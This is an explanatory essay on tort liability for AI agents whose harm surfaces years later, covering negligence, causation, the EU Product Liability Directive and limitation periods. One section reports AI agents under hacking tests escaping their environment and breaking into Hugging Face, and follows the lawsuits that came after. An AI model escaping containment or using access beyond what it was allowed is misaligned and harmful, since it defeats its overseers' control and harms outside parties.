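# Liability for AI agent actions whose harm appears long after the act

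## What makes late-appearing harm from an AI agent hard to bring to court?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Many of its mistakes are noticed within a week, such as a payment sent to the wrong account, but others take years to surface. For example, an agent might leave a patient off a recall list or set a machine slightly wrong. By the time anyone falls ill, the developer may have replaced the software several times, and the staff who installed it may have left.

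The injured person then turns to tort law, which lets people recover money from those whose wrongs or defective products have hurt them, even if the two sides never had a contract. Courts and legislatures have already had to adapt tort rules to injuries that appear late, such as those from asbestos, drugs with delayed side effects and missed diagnoses. The rules differ from place to place. Each American state largely has its own tort law, England has its common law, and EU countries keep separate national systems but share a regime for defective products.

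### The agent and the people around it

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses a vending machine to explain how agents differ from ordinary software. The machine dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button because an engineer fixed that response in advance. A spam filter trained on sample emails develops rules for sorting new mail that no programmer need have written. An agent goes further because its output is an action. Herbosch counts even systems under some human oversight as agents, because liability law has to deal with systems both with and without it. That seems right, since a clerk who approves an agent's four-hundredth scheduling decision of the day with barely a look provides little oversight.

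An AI agent usually involves four parties. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, though sometimes a different company builds each. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations, such as a hospital. The user is the person who gives the agent instructions or works with its output, such as a booking clerk. The injured third party may have had no dealings with the agent. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a hospital builds its own agent. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their care. When harm appears late, the patient is much worse off, because a person who never knew that software made a decision has little reason to suspect it years later.

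### What the claimant has to prove

The most general route is a claim in negligence. The claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. A hospital plainly owes one to its patients, but it is less clear whether a software developer owes one to strangers, especially when they have lost only money. The claimant must then show that the defendant breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care. An agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so the defendant is a company or a person. Even a careful company can release an agent that sometimes errs, so the agent's mistake does not by itself prove a breach. The claimant has to show that people were careless, for example by skipping a test or ignoring complaints. Finally, the claimant must show that this carelessness caused them damage.

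Causation normally means but-for causation, which requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's wrong. The English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969) shows how harsh this test can be. A night watchman came to a casualty department vomiting after drinking poisoned tea, and the doctor on duty sent him home without seeing him. He died of arsenic poisoning within hours. The judge found the doctor negligent but dismissed the widow's claim because treatment would probably have come too late to save her husband.

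Civil courts treat a disputed fact as proved if it is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in American courts, the preponderance of the evidence. Ordinarily, a claimant who shows a 51 per cent chance that the wrong caused the injury recovers in full, while one who shows a 49 per cent chance recovers nothing.

In a case about an AI agent, the but-for test can require the claimant to prove a long series of hypothetical events. If the breach was skipping a software test, the claimant must show that the test would have exposed the fault, that the developer would then have repaired it, and that the repaired agent would have treated this person differently on the day in question. Someone with the right version of the software and a record of its inputs might be able to show all this within a month of the act, but doing so after eight years is much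 harder.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove a defect in the product, damage, and a causal link between them. The claimant does not have to prove breach, so the maker's carefulness is in principle irrelevant. Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other circumstances, the product's ability to go on learning after release.

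American product liability law divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A producer is generally liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while many states require a claimant alleging a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Herbosch finds that AI does not fit neatly into the distinction between manufacturing and design, and argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. If courts agreed, claimants would avoid much of the argument about how else the developer could have built the system. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product in the first place.

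### The Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, Article 4 of the Product Liability Directive lists software among products. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), the German bill covers software whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a service. Liability requires no fault. The new EU rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only damage suffered by natural persons counts, and Article 6 limits it to death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property, other than the defective product itself and things used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Financial loss counts only where it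 results from one of these. A person whom an agent wrongly refuses a mortgage therefore gets nothing under the directive for the lost house purchase, though national law on other grounds may still help. The directive also sets its own time limits and contains some rules that ease the burden of proof.

A claimant cannot use the EU Product Liability Directive against a company until a national statute implements it, and the deadline for those statutes is 9 December 2026. At least four of the 27 member states have passed one. Hungary was first, publishing its Act on 16 December 2025, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which checked all 27 states in late summer, adds Lithuania (25 June 2026) and Croatia (7 July 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on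 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry published a draft in October, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

| Stage (late summer 2026; Germany and Austria as of 4 December) | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law exists | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
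| First steps, no draft published | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the countries in the second row may have finished during the autumn. Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along, although the Dutch bill was still before the lower house on 3 September, when the government answered questions from the committee handling it in the *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, which may not be far enough to treat software as a product.

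National laws will also differ because the directive leaves some choices to each country. For harm that takes years to appear, the most important choice is whether to keep the development risk defence. Under Article 11, a maker escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the product remained under the maker's control. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Covington lawyers updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft omits it. The same agent could therefore cause the same injury in Helsinki and Berlin, and only the patient in Helsinki would be compensated. The gap may be narrower for agents than for drugs, because a developer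 that keeps updating an agent from its own servers keeps control of it, so knowledge gained after release also counts. A&O Shearman also doubts that the maker of a learning AI system will always be able to use the defence.

An AI agent's release date determines whether the new directive or the 1985 one applies. The new directive originally covered products released after 9 December 2026 and the old one those released before that day, which left products released on the day itself under neither until a correction in May 2026. An agent released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, where lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product. It might still come under the new rules if it changes enough after release. A&O Shearman reads the German bill as treating a substantially modified product as new, and says continuous learning may amount to such a modification. No court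 has yet ruled on how much learning that takes.

The new EU rules do not apply in England, which still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 directive. Northern Ireland, however, must adopt the new rules by the same date as the member states, according to CMS.

### Latent, diffuse and probabilistic harm

Late-appearing harm can be hard to sue over for largely unrelated reasons. Each hypothetical case below involves only one of them.

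Latent harm exists, or is under way, before anyone can detect it. Suppose an agent runs a quarry's dust extraction too low for two years, and a worker who has never had another dusty job develops silicosis a decade later. Only silica dust causes silicosis, so the cause of the illness is clear, but the delay makes damage hard to establish. For most of that decade the worker has no symptoms to show a court, and it is hard to say whether scarring without symptoms is an injury yet. Meanwhile, a time limit for suing may be running. A breach or defect also becomes harder to prove as time passes, because the proof depends on knowing what the software was like when the agent acted.

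Diffuse harm can involve many victims or many contributors. If a billing agent overcharges two million customers by three dollars each, the error is on every statement and anyone can trace it, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over it. Damage is again the difficult element, this time because each person's loss is so small. (The new European rules remove one obstacle of this sort by dropping the old €500 deductible for property damage.) When many contributors produce one injury, the difficult element is causation. For example, agents at a dozen factories might each let slightly too much waste into a river, and a fish farm downstream loses its stock. Each factory can argue that the fish would have died even without its share of the waste, and if all twelve are right, the but-for test clears every one of them.

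Probabilistic harm shows up as a raised risk across a group, but nobody can trace it with certainty in one person. Suppose an ambulance-dispatch agent ranks chest pain too low for a month, and deaths in the region rise from the usual 40 to 55. The harm is known by the following month, a single agent is at fault, and each death is as serious an injury as the law recognises. Yet no doctor can pick out the people who would have lived. Causation is hard to prove because the evidence describes the group, while a claim must meet the balance of probabilities for one named person.

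Herbosch argues that the causal puzzles AI raises closely resemble those of medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain what a treatment would have done for the patient, and that courts can extend the answers they have worked out there. He disagrees with the many scholars who, according to him, consider AI too opaque and unpredictable for the existing rules, and whose proposals range from legal personhood for AI systems to treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The malpractice comparison works well for probabilistic harm, since the dispatch example would be much the same if the dispatcher were a tired human. It is weaker for latent harm, because a malpractice trial usually starts from a patient's file that records what the doctor saw and did, and an agent may leave no comparable record.

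It matters which difficulty a claimant has, because a remedy for one does little for the others. More time to sue would help the quarry worker but not the relatives of the people who died waiting for an ambulance. Letting customers sue as a group would help in the three-dollar case but not in the case of the twelve factories. One difficulty can also make another worse. A detailed record, read soon after the event, might have shown which callers the agent had ranked wrongly and so turned a statistic into a set of individual cases, but detailed records tend to be the first to be lost as time passes.

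### Two invented cases

Two cases, both invented, serve as test cases for the rules on time, causation and proof.

In Case A, a developer releases an AI agent in January 2027 that manages follow-up appointments, and a hospital uses it. The agent wrongly postpones follow-up scans for 10,000 patients. Doctors would have expected 100 late-stage cancers among that many patients, but between 2030 and 2033 they find 150. The agent's logs, the automatic records of what it received, did and produced, were deleted after six months.

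In Case B, a coding agent, which writes and changes software, introduces a security flaw into a company's payroll system in 2027. An attacker exploits the flaw in 2031.

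## Who answers for what an agent did, and does a long delay break the link?

The patients in Case A could sue the hospital that used the agent, the developer that built it, or both. They could also sue the clerk whose job was to watch its bookings, though a clerk could rarely pay the damages. Their choice of defendant affects what they must prove, because each owed them different duties and knew different things about the agent.

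### Developer, deployer or user

Few claims about AI harm have reached the English courts, so the best guide to English law is an expert opinion, the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. It concludes that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most AI harms. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. The Taskforce published it on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). It binds no court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that judges will find it persuasive.

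The easiest way to sue an organisation is often through vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for another's wrong. If a human clerk had carelessly postponed the scans, the hospital would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well. This doesn't apply when the clerk is software, because vicarious liability requires a second person who has committed a wrong, and in English law an AI is not a person. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that an employer remains vicariously liable for a human employee who wrongly uses an AI. But a hospital that replaces its clerks with an agent seems to escape the vicarious liability it had for the clerks' wrongs.

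Non-delegable duties close much of that gap. An organisation with such a duty can give the work to someone else but stays responsible for how it turns out. Employers owe staff a safe system of work on these terms, and hospitals owe patients safe treatment. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it took on. After paying the patient, the trust can claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

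It is less clear how badly the agent must perform before the hospital is liable. Mishcon de Reya reads the statement as making the hospital liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI. However, in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court treated the duty as one to ensure that whoever did the work took reasonable care. That case concerned a girl who suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. Software does not take care in that sense, so the natural test would be whether a careful human doing the same job would have made the same error. Case A's patients would probably succeed on that test, since a careful clerk does not postpone 10,000 follow-up scans. It should not matter that booking is clerical work, because in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) the Supreme Court held a hospital responsible for wrong information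 about waiting times that a receptionist gave to a man with a head injury.

A negligence claim against the developer is harder, because the developer has usually never dealt with the patient. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a company that builds a scan-reading application may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A company that builds only the underlying general-purpose model may owe a duty where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes careless users and makers of narrow applications as more likely defendants than companies that build general-purpose models. Two features of agents make developer liability more likely. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy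 of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A developer that keeps sending out updates may also take on a duty of care by doing so, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists among the surprising findings in the Taskforce's statement.

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable, including the maker of a defective component, so a patient could sue both the company that sold the agent and the one that supplied the model inside it. A hospital that only uses the agent is not a manufacturer, but it can become one under Article 8 if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. This might happen if the hospital retrained a downloaded model on its own records.

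American claimants also tend to make claims against the maker first. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a newspaper guide to the law, says experts see the company that created the agent as the most obvious target. The deployer may also be liable, and defendants can bring claims against each other.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 as the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It covers developers, deployers and users. Defendants can still raise any other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people.

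California lawmakers abolished the autonomy defence before any court had ruled on it, according to the Assembly's bill analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). They worried that defendants would use it to present the agent as an independent cause, which in American law can cut off the responsibility of whoever acted earlier. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, by removing arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The enacted text addresses most of that objection, because a plaintiff suing in negligence must still prove a careless act and a causal link, and the developer may still show that it could not have foreseen the harm.

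Telling the banned argument from the permitted one is harder. A developer may not argue that the agent decided by itself to postpone the scans, but it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen an agent postponing them. A competent lawyer can often turn the first argument into the second, and the statute leaves it to judges to prevent this.

### Foreseeability and the passage of time

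A claimant who passes the but-for test must also show legal causation, which American lawyers call proximate cause. The court asks whether the injury is connected closely enough to the wrong to make the defendant pay for it, and the main test is foreseeability. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour and sparks from welding at a wharf set it alight. The company chartering the ship was not liable for the fire damage because, on the evidence, nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

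Courts usually require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. The explosion was unexpected, but burns were an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, so the boy won. This rule helps people injured by agents. If missed scans were a foreseeable result of getting appointments wrong, the agent's developer can be liable for them even if no engineer imagined how the agent would reach its bad decision.

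A long delay does not break the link by itself. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, no lapse of time is enough to excuse the defendant if the original wrong clearly still mattered. This is harder to prove after a long period because other causes accumulate. A cancer that doctors find in 2033 can therefore be the legal result of an agent postponing a scan in 2027. An event between the postponement and the diagnosis is a greater threat to the claim than the delay itself.

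### Later events that can cut off responsibility

The agent's own decision comes between the developer's work and the injury, so English defendants may call it an intervening act. The Taskforce responds by comparing an autonomous AI with a child. Mandagere explains that courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain of causation, even when the act is deliberate. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), for example, a four-year-old wandered out of a nursery school onto a road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The education authority had to compensate the driver's widow because it had let the child get out.

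The comparison is useful because it directs attention to the adult who should have been supervising, but it has limits. Adults can predict fairly well what a four-year-old will do near an open gate, whereas a developer may be unable to list what a capable agent will try. The drafters concede that some of a model's output will be unpredictable and hence unforeseeable. Unlike a parent, a developer designs the agent and sells access to it, which is a reason to expect more of the developer.

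Suppose that one of Case A's patients, still waiting for a scan in 2029, tells a family doctor about a new symptom and the doctor carelessly sends the patient home. The hospital and the developer would both blame the doctor. English courts rarely accept this argument from the first wrongdoer. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee injured a leg in a fall for which the bank was responsible, and a surgeon then negligently advised amputation. The Court of Appeal held the bank liable for a quarter of the damages for the amputation and the hospital trust for the rest. Only grossly negligent treatment would have relieved the bank of this liability. American law similarly treats ordinary medical error as a normal risk of injuring someone.

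Whether a software update breaks the link depends on the facts. If the developer replaced the scheduling module in 2028 and the new module carried over the old fault, the original mistake is still a cause of the harm. If the replacement was sound but the hospital's contractor set it up wrongly, the contractor's error caused the later postponements, and the developer has a good answer to those claims. When the same developer made both versions, the patient can sue it either way, but must still prove which version was running and what was careless about it.

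### The hacker in Case B

The developer in Case B can blame the criminal who broke into the payroll system in 2031. A third party's deliberate crime is the kind of later event most likely to cut off responsibility, but it does not do so when the purpose of the duty was to guard against that crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The decorator had to pay because his duty of care included securing the house against thieves. Under the *Restatement*, too, a crime does not cut off responsibility when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

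A security flaw in payroll software is much like the unlocked door. If the coding agent introduced a well-known type of flaw in 2027 and the developer carelessly failed to test for it, the attack is what a careful developer would have tried to prevent. The four-year gap makes little difference, since the flaw remained open throughout. The answer could change if the company's own scanner found the flaw in 2029 and nobody fixed it. A court would then probably reduce the company's damages for its own carelessness and, in an extreme case, might hold that the decision to leave a known flaw open had become the real cause of the harm. A contract between the company and the developer may also cap what the company can recover.

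The employees whose data the attacker stole are in a different position. In *Dittman v UPMC* (2018), hackers took personal data on about 62,000 workers at a Pennsylvania medical centre, and the state's supreme court let the workers' negligence claim go ahead. Their employer had allegedly created the opportunity for the theft by collecting the data and storing it without adequate protection. In England, the High Court in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) rejected a negligence claim over a hack because data protection statutes already covered the matter, so English employees would have to rely mainly on data protection law.

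Under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, a maker's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a cybersecurity weakness, as the recitals mention. But the directive covers little of the loss here, because stolen wages are a purely financial loss and leaked data is neither destroyed nor corrupted. An employee who developed a medically recognised psychological illness after the theft could claim, though the company could not.

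### The moment at which the law judges the defendant

If Case A comes to trial in 2034, everyone in court will know how the agent failed, but courts try to ignore such hindsight when deciding negligence. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men had been paralysed during minor operations in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped through invisible cracks into glass containers of anaesthetic. They lost because no careful anaesthetist knew of that danger in 1947, and Lord Justice Denning warned against viewing the accident through 1954 spectacles. A court in 2034 should likewise ask what a careful developer would have done in 2027. If an agent runs for years, the court may need to ask this about several dates, since a developer that keeps operating it after complaints arrive makes a new choice with better information.

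Courts must also decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a trading program on a cryptocurrency exchange. When a fault at the exchange cut off its price data, the program fell back on an extreme price that its programmer had written in for emergencies, and sold ether, a digital currency, for about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades and claimed that the contracts were void for mistake, which depended on whether the other side knew of the mistake. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew, from the writing of the code until the trades took place. He had not known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake, so the exchange lost. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

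*Quoine* is a contract case about a program that always gave the same response to the same input. An agent built on machine learning may do something that no programmer chose, so a court looking for the programmer's intention might find none. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce cites the case to suggest that courts will look at the data developers used to train the system and how they tested its outputs. This seems the right adaptation, because test results and complaints show what the developer could have known about the agent's behaviour even if nobody predicted the particular act.

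Product liability has its own timetable, and the new directive moves the relevant date.

| Legal question | Moment that counts |
|---|---|
| Was the defendant careless? (negligence, England and the United States) | When the defendant acted or failed to act |
| Was the product defective? (1985 EU rules and England) | When the maker put it into circulation |
| Was the design defective? (many American states) | When the seller sold or distributed it |
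| Was the product defective? (new directive, Article 7(2)(e)) | Release, or the end of the maker's control if that comes later |

Under Article 4, a maker has control as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does so. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers therefore keeps control until it switches the agent off. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at release, but Article 11(2) removes that defence where the defect comes from software within the maker's control, from an update, or from the lack of an update necessary for safety. If Case A's agent worked properly in January 2027 and a later update made it postpone scans, the developer could not escape liability by showing that the agent was sound at release.

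The development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), which covers undiscoverable defects, depends on the same period, because knowledge gained while the maker keeps control counts against the maker. Suppose researchers work out only in 2030 how to detect the fault that postponed the scans, while the developer still controls the agent. On a literal reading the defence fails, even though nobody could have found the fault when the agent postponed the scans. No court has yet decided the point, and courts may well resist making a company pay for a fault it could not have known about at the time.

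This defence may protect developers less than they hope. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when the risk was known but no test could find the virus in a particular bag of blood. The English High Court, applying the 1985 rules, refused the defence because the maker has to show that the defect itself was undiscoverable, not just that it couldn't tell which bag contained it. Developers know that agents sometimes make wrong decisions, so the defence almost disappears if courts describe the defect that broadly. It would survive if they described the defect more narrowly, for example as a particular unsuspected interaction between two tools.

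### Whether foreseeability can bear the load

Businesses buy agents partly because agents can find solutions that nobody specified in advance. This worries some scholars, since liability would be weakest for the most inventive systems. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure hard to predict. Herbosch is optimistic about existing tort rules and would keep applying them. The medical comparison gives him some support, since doctors cannot predict how each patient will react to a drug, yet courts have still been able to tell careful prescribing from careless.

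The best argument for negligence liability is that the standard of care rises as knowledge grows. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warn in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* that developers may greatly increase their exposure to liability if they fall short of the industry's leading safety practices. A test that one company publishes can therefore become evidence against a rival that skipped it, and developers have a reason to invest in safety because it protects them in court. The paper also finds considerable uncertainty about how American courts will treat harm that third parties cause by misusing a model, so this protection is hard to measure in advance.

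Weil (2024) argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. To prove negligence, a claimant must normally identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. If nobody knows how to make an advanced system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and the victims bear the risk that remains after reasonable care. Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts have treated blasting with explosives. The developer would then pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been, and would have to consider whether to release the system at all.

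American courts usually treat an activity as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, only if it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite can qualify, but a widely used office agent, such as an appointment scheduler, may meet neither condition. In English law, strict liability can still require that the harm was foreseeable. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped underground for years before tests in 1983 found it in a water company's borehole. The claim did not depend on carelessness, but the House of Lords dismissed it because nobody could have foreseen such pollution when the spills occurred. A legislature that wants developers to bear the cost of unforeseeable latent harm has to write that into the statute.

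Foreseeability should be fairly easy to show in Cases A and B, because missed appointments are an obvious risk of an agent that makes appointments, and security flaws are an obvious risk of one that writes code. The patients would find it harder to show in 2033 what a careful developer should have done in 2027. Under strict liability they wouldn't have to show this, but they would still have to prove causation. The dispute over foreseeability matters more for agents that do things well outside their job.

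### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved roughly 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune, so others have brought the first cases.

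Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. The suit relies on California's computer crime statute, which requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It invokes AB 316 to counter any suggestion that the agents alone were responsible. It seeks a court order, not damages. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show an injury of their own, so LASST pleads that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

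On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, citing the same break-in, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state seeks court orders, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California appears to be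 singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). By early December, no ruling had been reported in either the LASST suit or California's.

The strongest evidence of foreseeability is the sequence of events that LASST pleads. Agents allegedly reached the internet by 26 May and took over an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within days. If LASST can prove this, OpenAI had warnings that very few defendants in latent-harm cases will have had. The suits may still help later claimants, because each publicised escape makes it harder for any developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

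They will settle less about negligence, because none is an ordinary compensation claim by an injured person. The harm was also immediate. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and told OpenAI within days, and investigators could still read the agents' recorded reasoning. In Case A, the agent's logs are long gone by the time the patients fall ill.

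## When does the time to sue start, and when does it end?

Besides the missing records, the patients in Case A face deadlines. A limitation period is the time a person has to start a claim, and a defendant who shows that the claimant missed it normally wins, however strong the rest of the case. Periods of two to six years are common. Older statutes counted them from the date of the wrong or the damage, which works for a road accident because the victim knows the same day what happened. With a hidden injury, the period can end before the victim notices the injury.

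### Counting from discovery

Tom Urie worked as a fireman on steam locomotives for about thirty years and breathed in silica dust from the sand the engines dropped on the rails for grip. He became too ill to work in 1940, doctors diagnosed silicosis, and he sued the railroad in 1941 under a federal statute that allowed three years. The railroad argued that he had sued too late because he must have had the disease, without knowing it, since before late 1938. In *Urie v Thompson* (1949), the US Supreme Court refused to penalise his "blameless ignorance" and counted the three years from when the effects of the dust appeared. This is called the discovery rule, under which the period starts when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the injury.

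In the English case *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), steel workers had inhaled dust that scarred their lungs long before they felt ill. The House of Lords held that the six years then allowed for suing had started with the first real damage, even if nobody could have detected it, so the men's claims had expired before they knew about them. The judges felt bound by the wording of the statute, though Lord Reid thought the result unjustifiable. Parliament then passed the Limitation Act 1963, which allowed late claims by people who had not known the decisive facts. Its successor, the Limitation Act 1980, gives an injured person three years from the injury or, if later, from learning that the injury is significant, what act or omission it is attributable to, and who the defendant is. A judge may also let a late claim proceed where that is fair.

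Hidden damage to buildings raised the same problem. Engineers designed a factory chimney in 1969 with an unsuitable lining, and by April 1970 it had cracked near the top, where nobody looked. The owner found the cracks in 1977 and sued in 1978. In *Pirelli v Oscar Faber* (1983), the House of Lords counted six years from the cracking, so the deadline had passed in 1976, a year before the owner found the cracks. Parliament responded with the Latent Damage Act 1986. A claimant in negligence whose loss is not a personal injury now has six years from the damage or three years from learning of it, whichever ends later, but never more than fifteen years from the careless act.

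For someone injured by an agent, the deadline to sue can depend heavily on what counts as discovery. William Kubrick, an American veteran, learned in 1969 that an antibiotic had probably damaged his hearing, but only in 1971 that his doctors should not have used it. In *United States v Kubrick* (1979), the Supreme Court started the two-year period in 1969, because he knew of the injury and its cause and could have asked whether anyone was to blame. A patient in Case A might know in 2031 that a late scan let a cancer grow, but still assume that the hospital was just busy. Under *Kubrick*, the period for suing the hospital may already be running.

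### The final deadline and the reasons for it

A discovery rule on its own could leave a company open to claims forever. Many legislatures therefore add a longstop, a final deadline that runs from the defendant's act or the product's release, regardless of what the victim knew. American lawyers call this a statute of repose.

*CTS Corp v Waldburger* (2014) shows the difference. An electronics company sold a site in Asheville, North Carolina, in 1987. In 2009, residents on and near the site learned that solvents had contaminated their well water, and they sued two years later. A federal statute gives victims of such pollution a discovery rule, but the Supreme Court held that the rule does not override North Carolina's ten-year statute of repose. The ten years ran from the company's last act, so the claims had expired in 1997, twelve years before the residents learned of the contamination.

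Supporters of longstops argue first that witnesses die and papers disappear over time, so a company may no longer be able to show that it took care. This argument is weaker for software than for most products, since a developer can keep an exact copy of a program for decades at little cost. Lost evidence also tends to hurt the claimant more than the company, because the claimant normally has to prove the case.

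The argument from insurance is better. Insurers set premiums by estimating future claims, and they cannot easily price a policy on a product that might produce claims forty years later. They also have little experience of how often AI agents cause injuries that appear late. In a commentary on the European case described below, the law firm Linklaters gives insurability and legal certainty as reasons for limiting strict liability in time. A developer that must pay even without fault cannot eliminate the risk by being careful, so it needs insurance more than a defendant in negligence does.

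The third reason is finality. At some point a company should be able to close its accounts, and courts should stop judging old products by later safety standards. The people who lose out are those who could not have sued earlier. A chapter in Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) argues that England's ten-year longstop often ends claims before injured people could reasonably have known that a product had hurt them. The longstop also weakens group claims, because many potential members lose their rights before any of them speaks to a lawyer.

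### American deadlines

American states differ on whether to have a longstop for products. California has no general one. Tennessee normally allows ten years from the first purchase, with exceptions for asbestos and silicone breast implants. Texas allows fifteen years from the sale, with an exception for diseases that a person contracts through exposure to the product and that show no symptoms within the fifteen years. Legislators wrote such exceptions with toxic substances in mind. A cancer that grew because software postponed a scan is hard to describe as a disease caused by exposure to the software, so a Texas patient in Case A might fall outside the exception.

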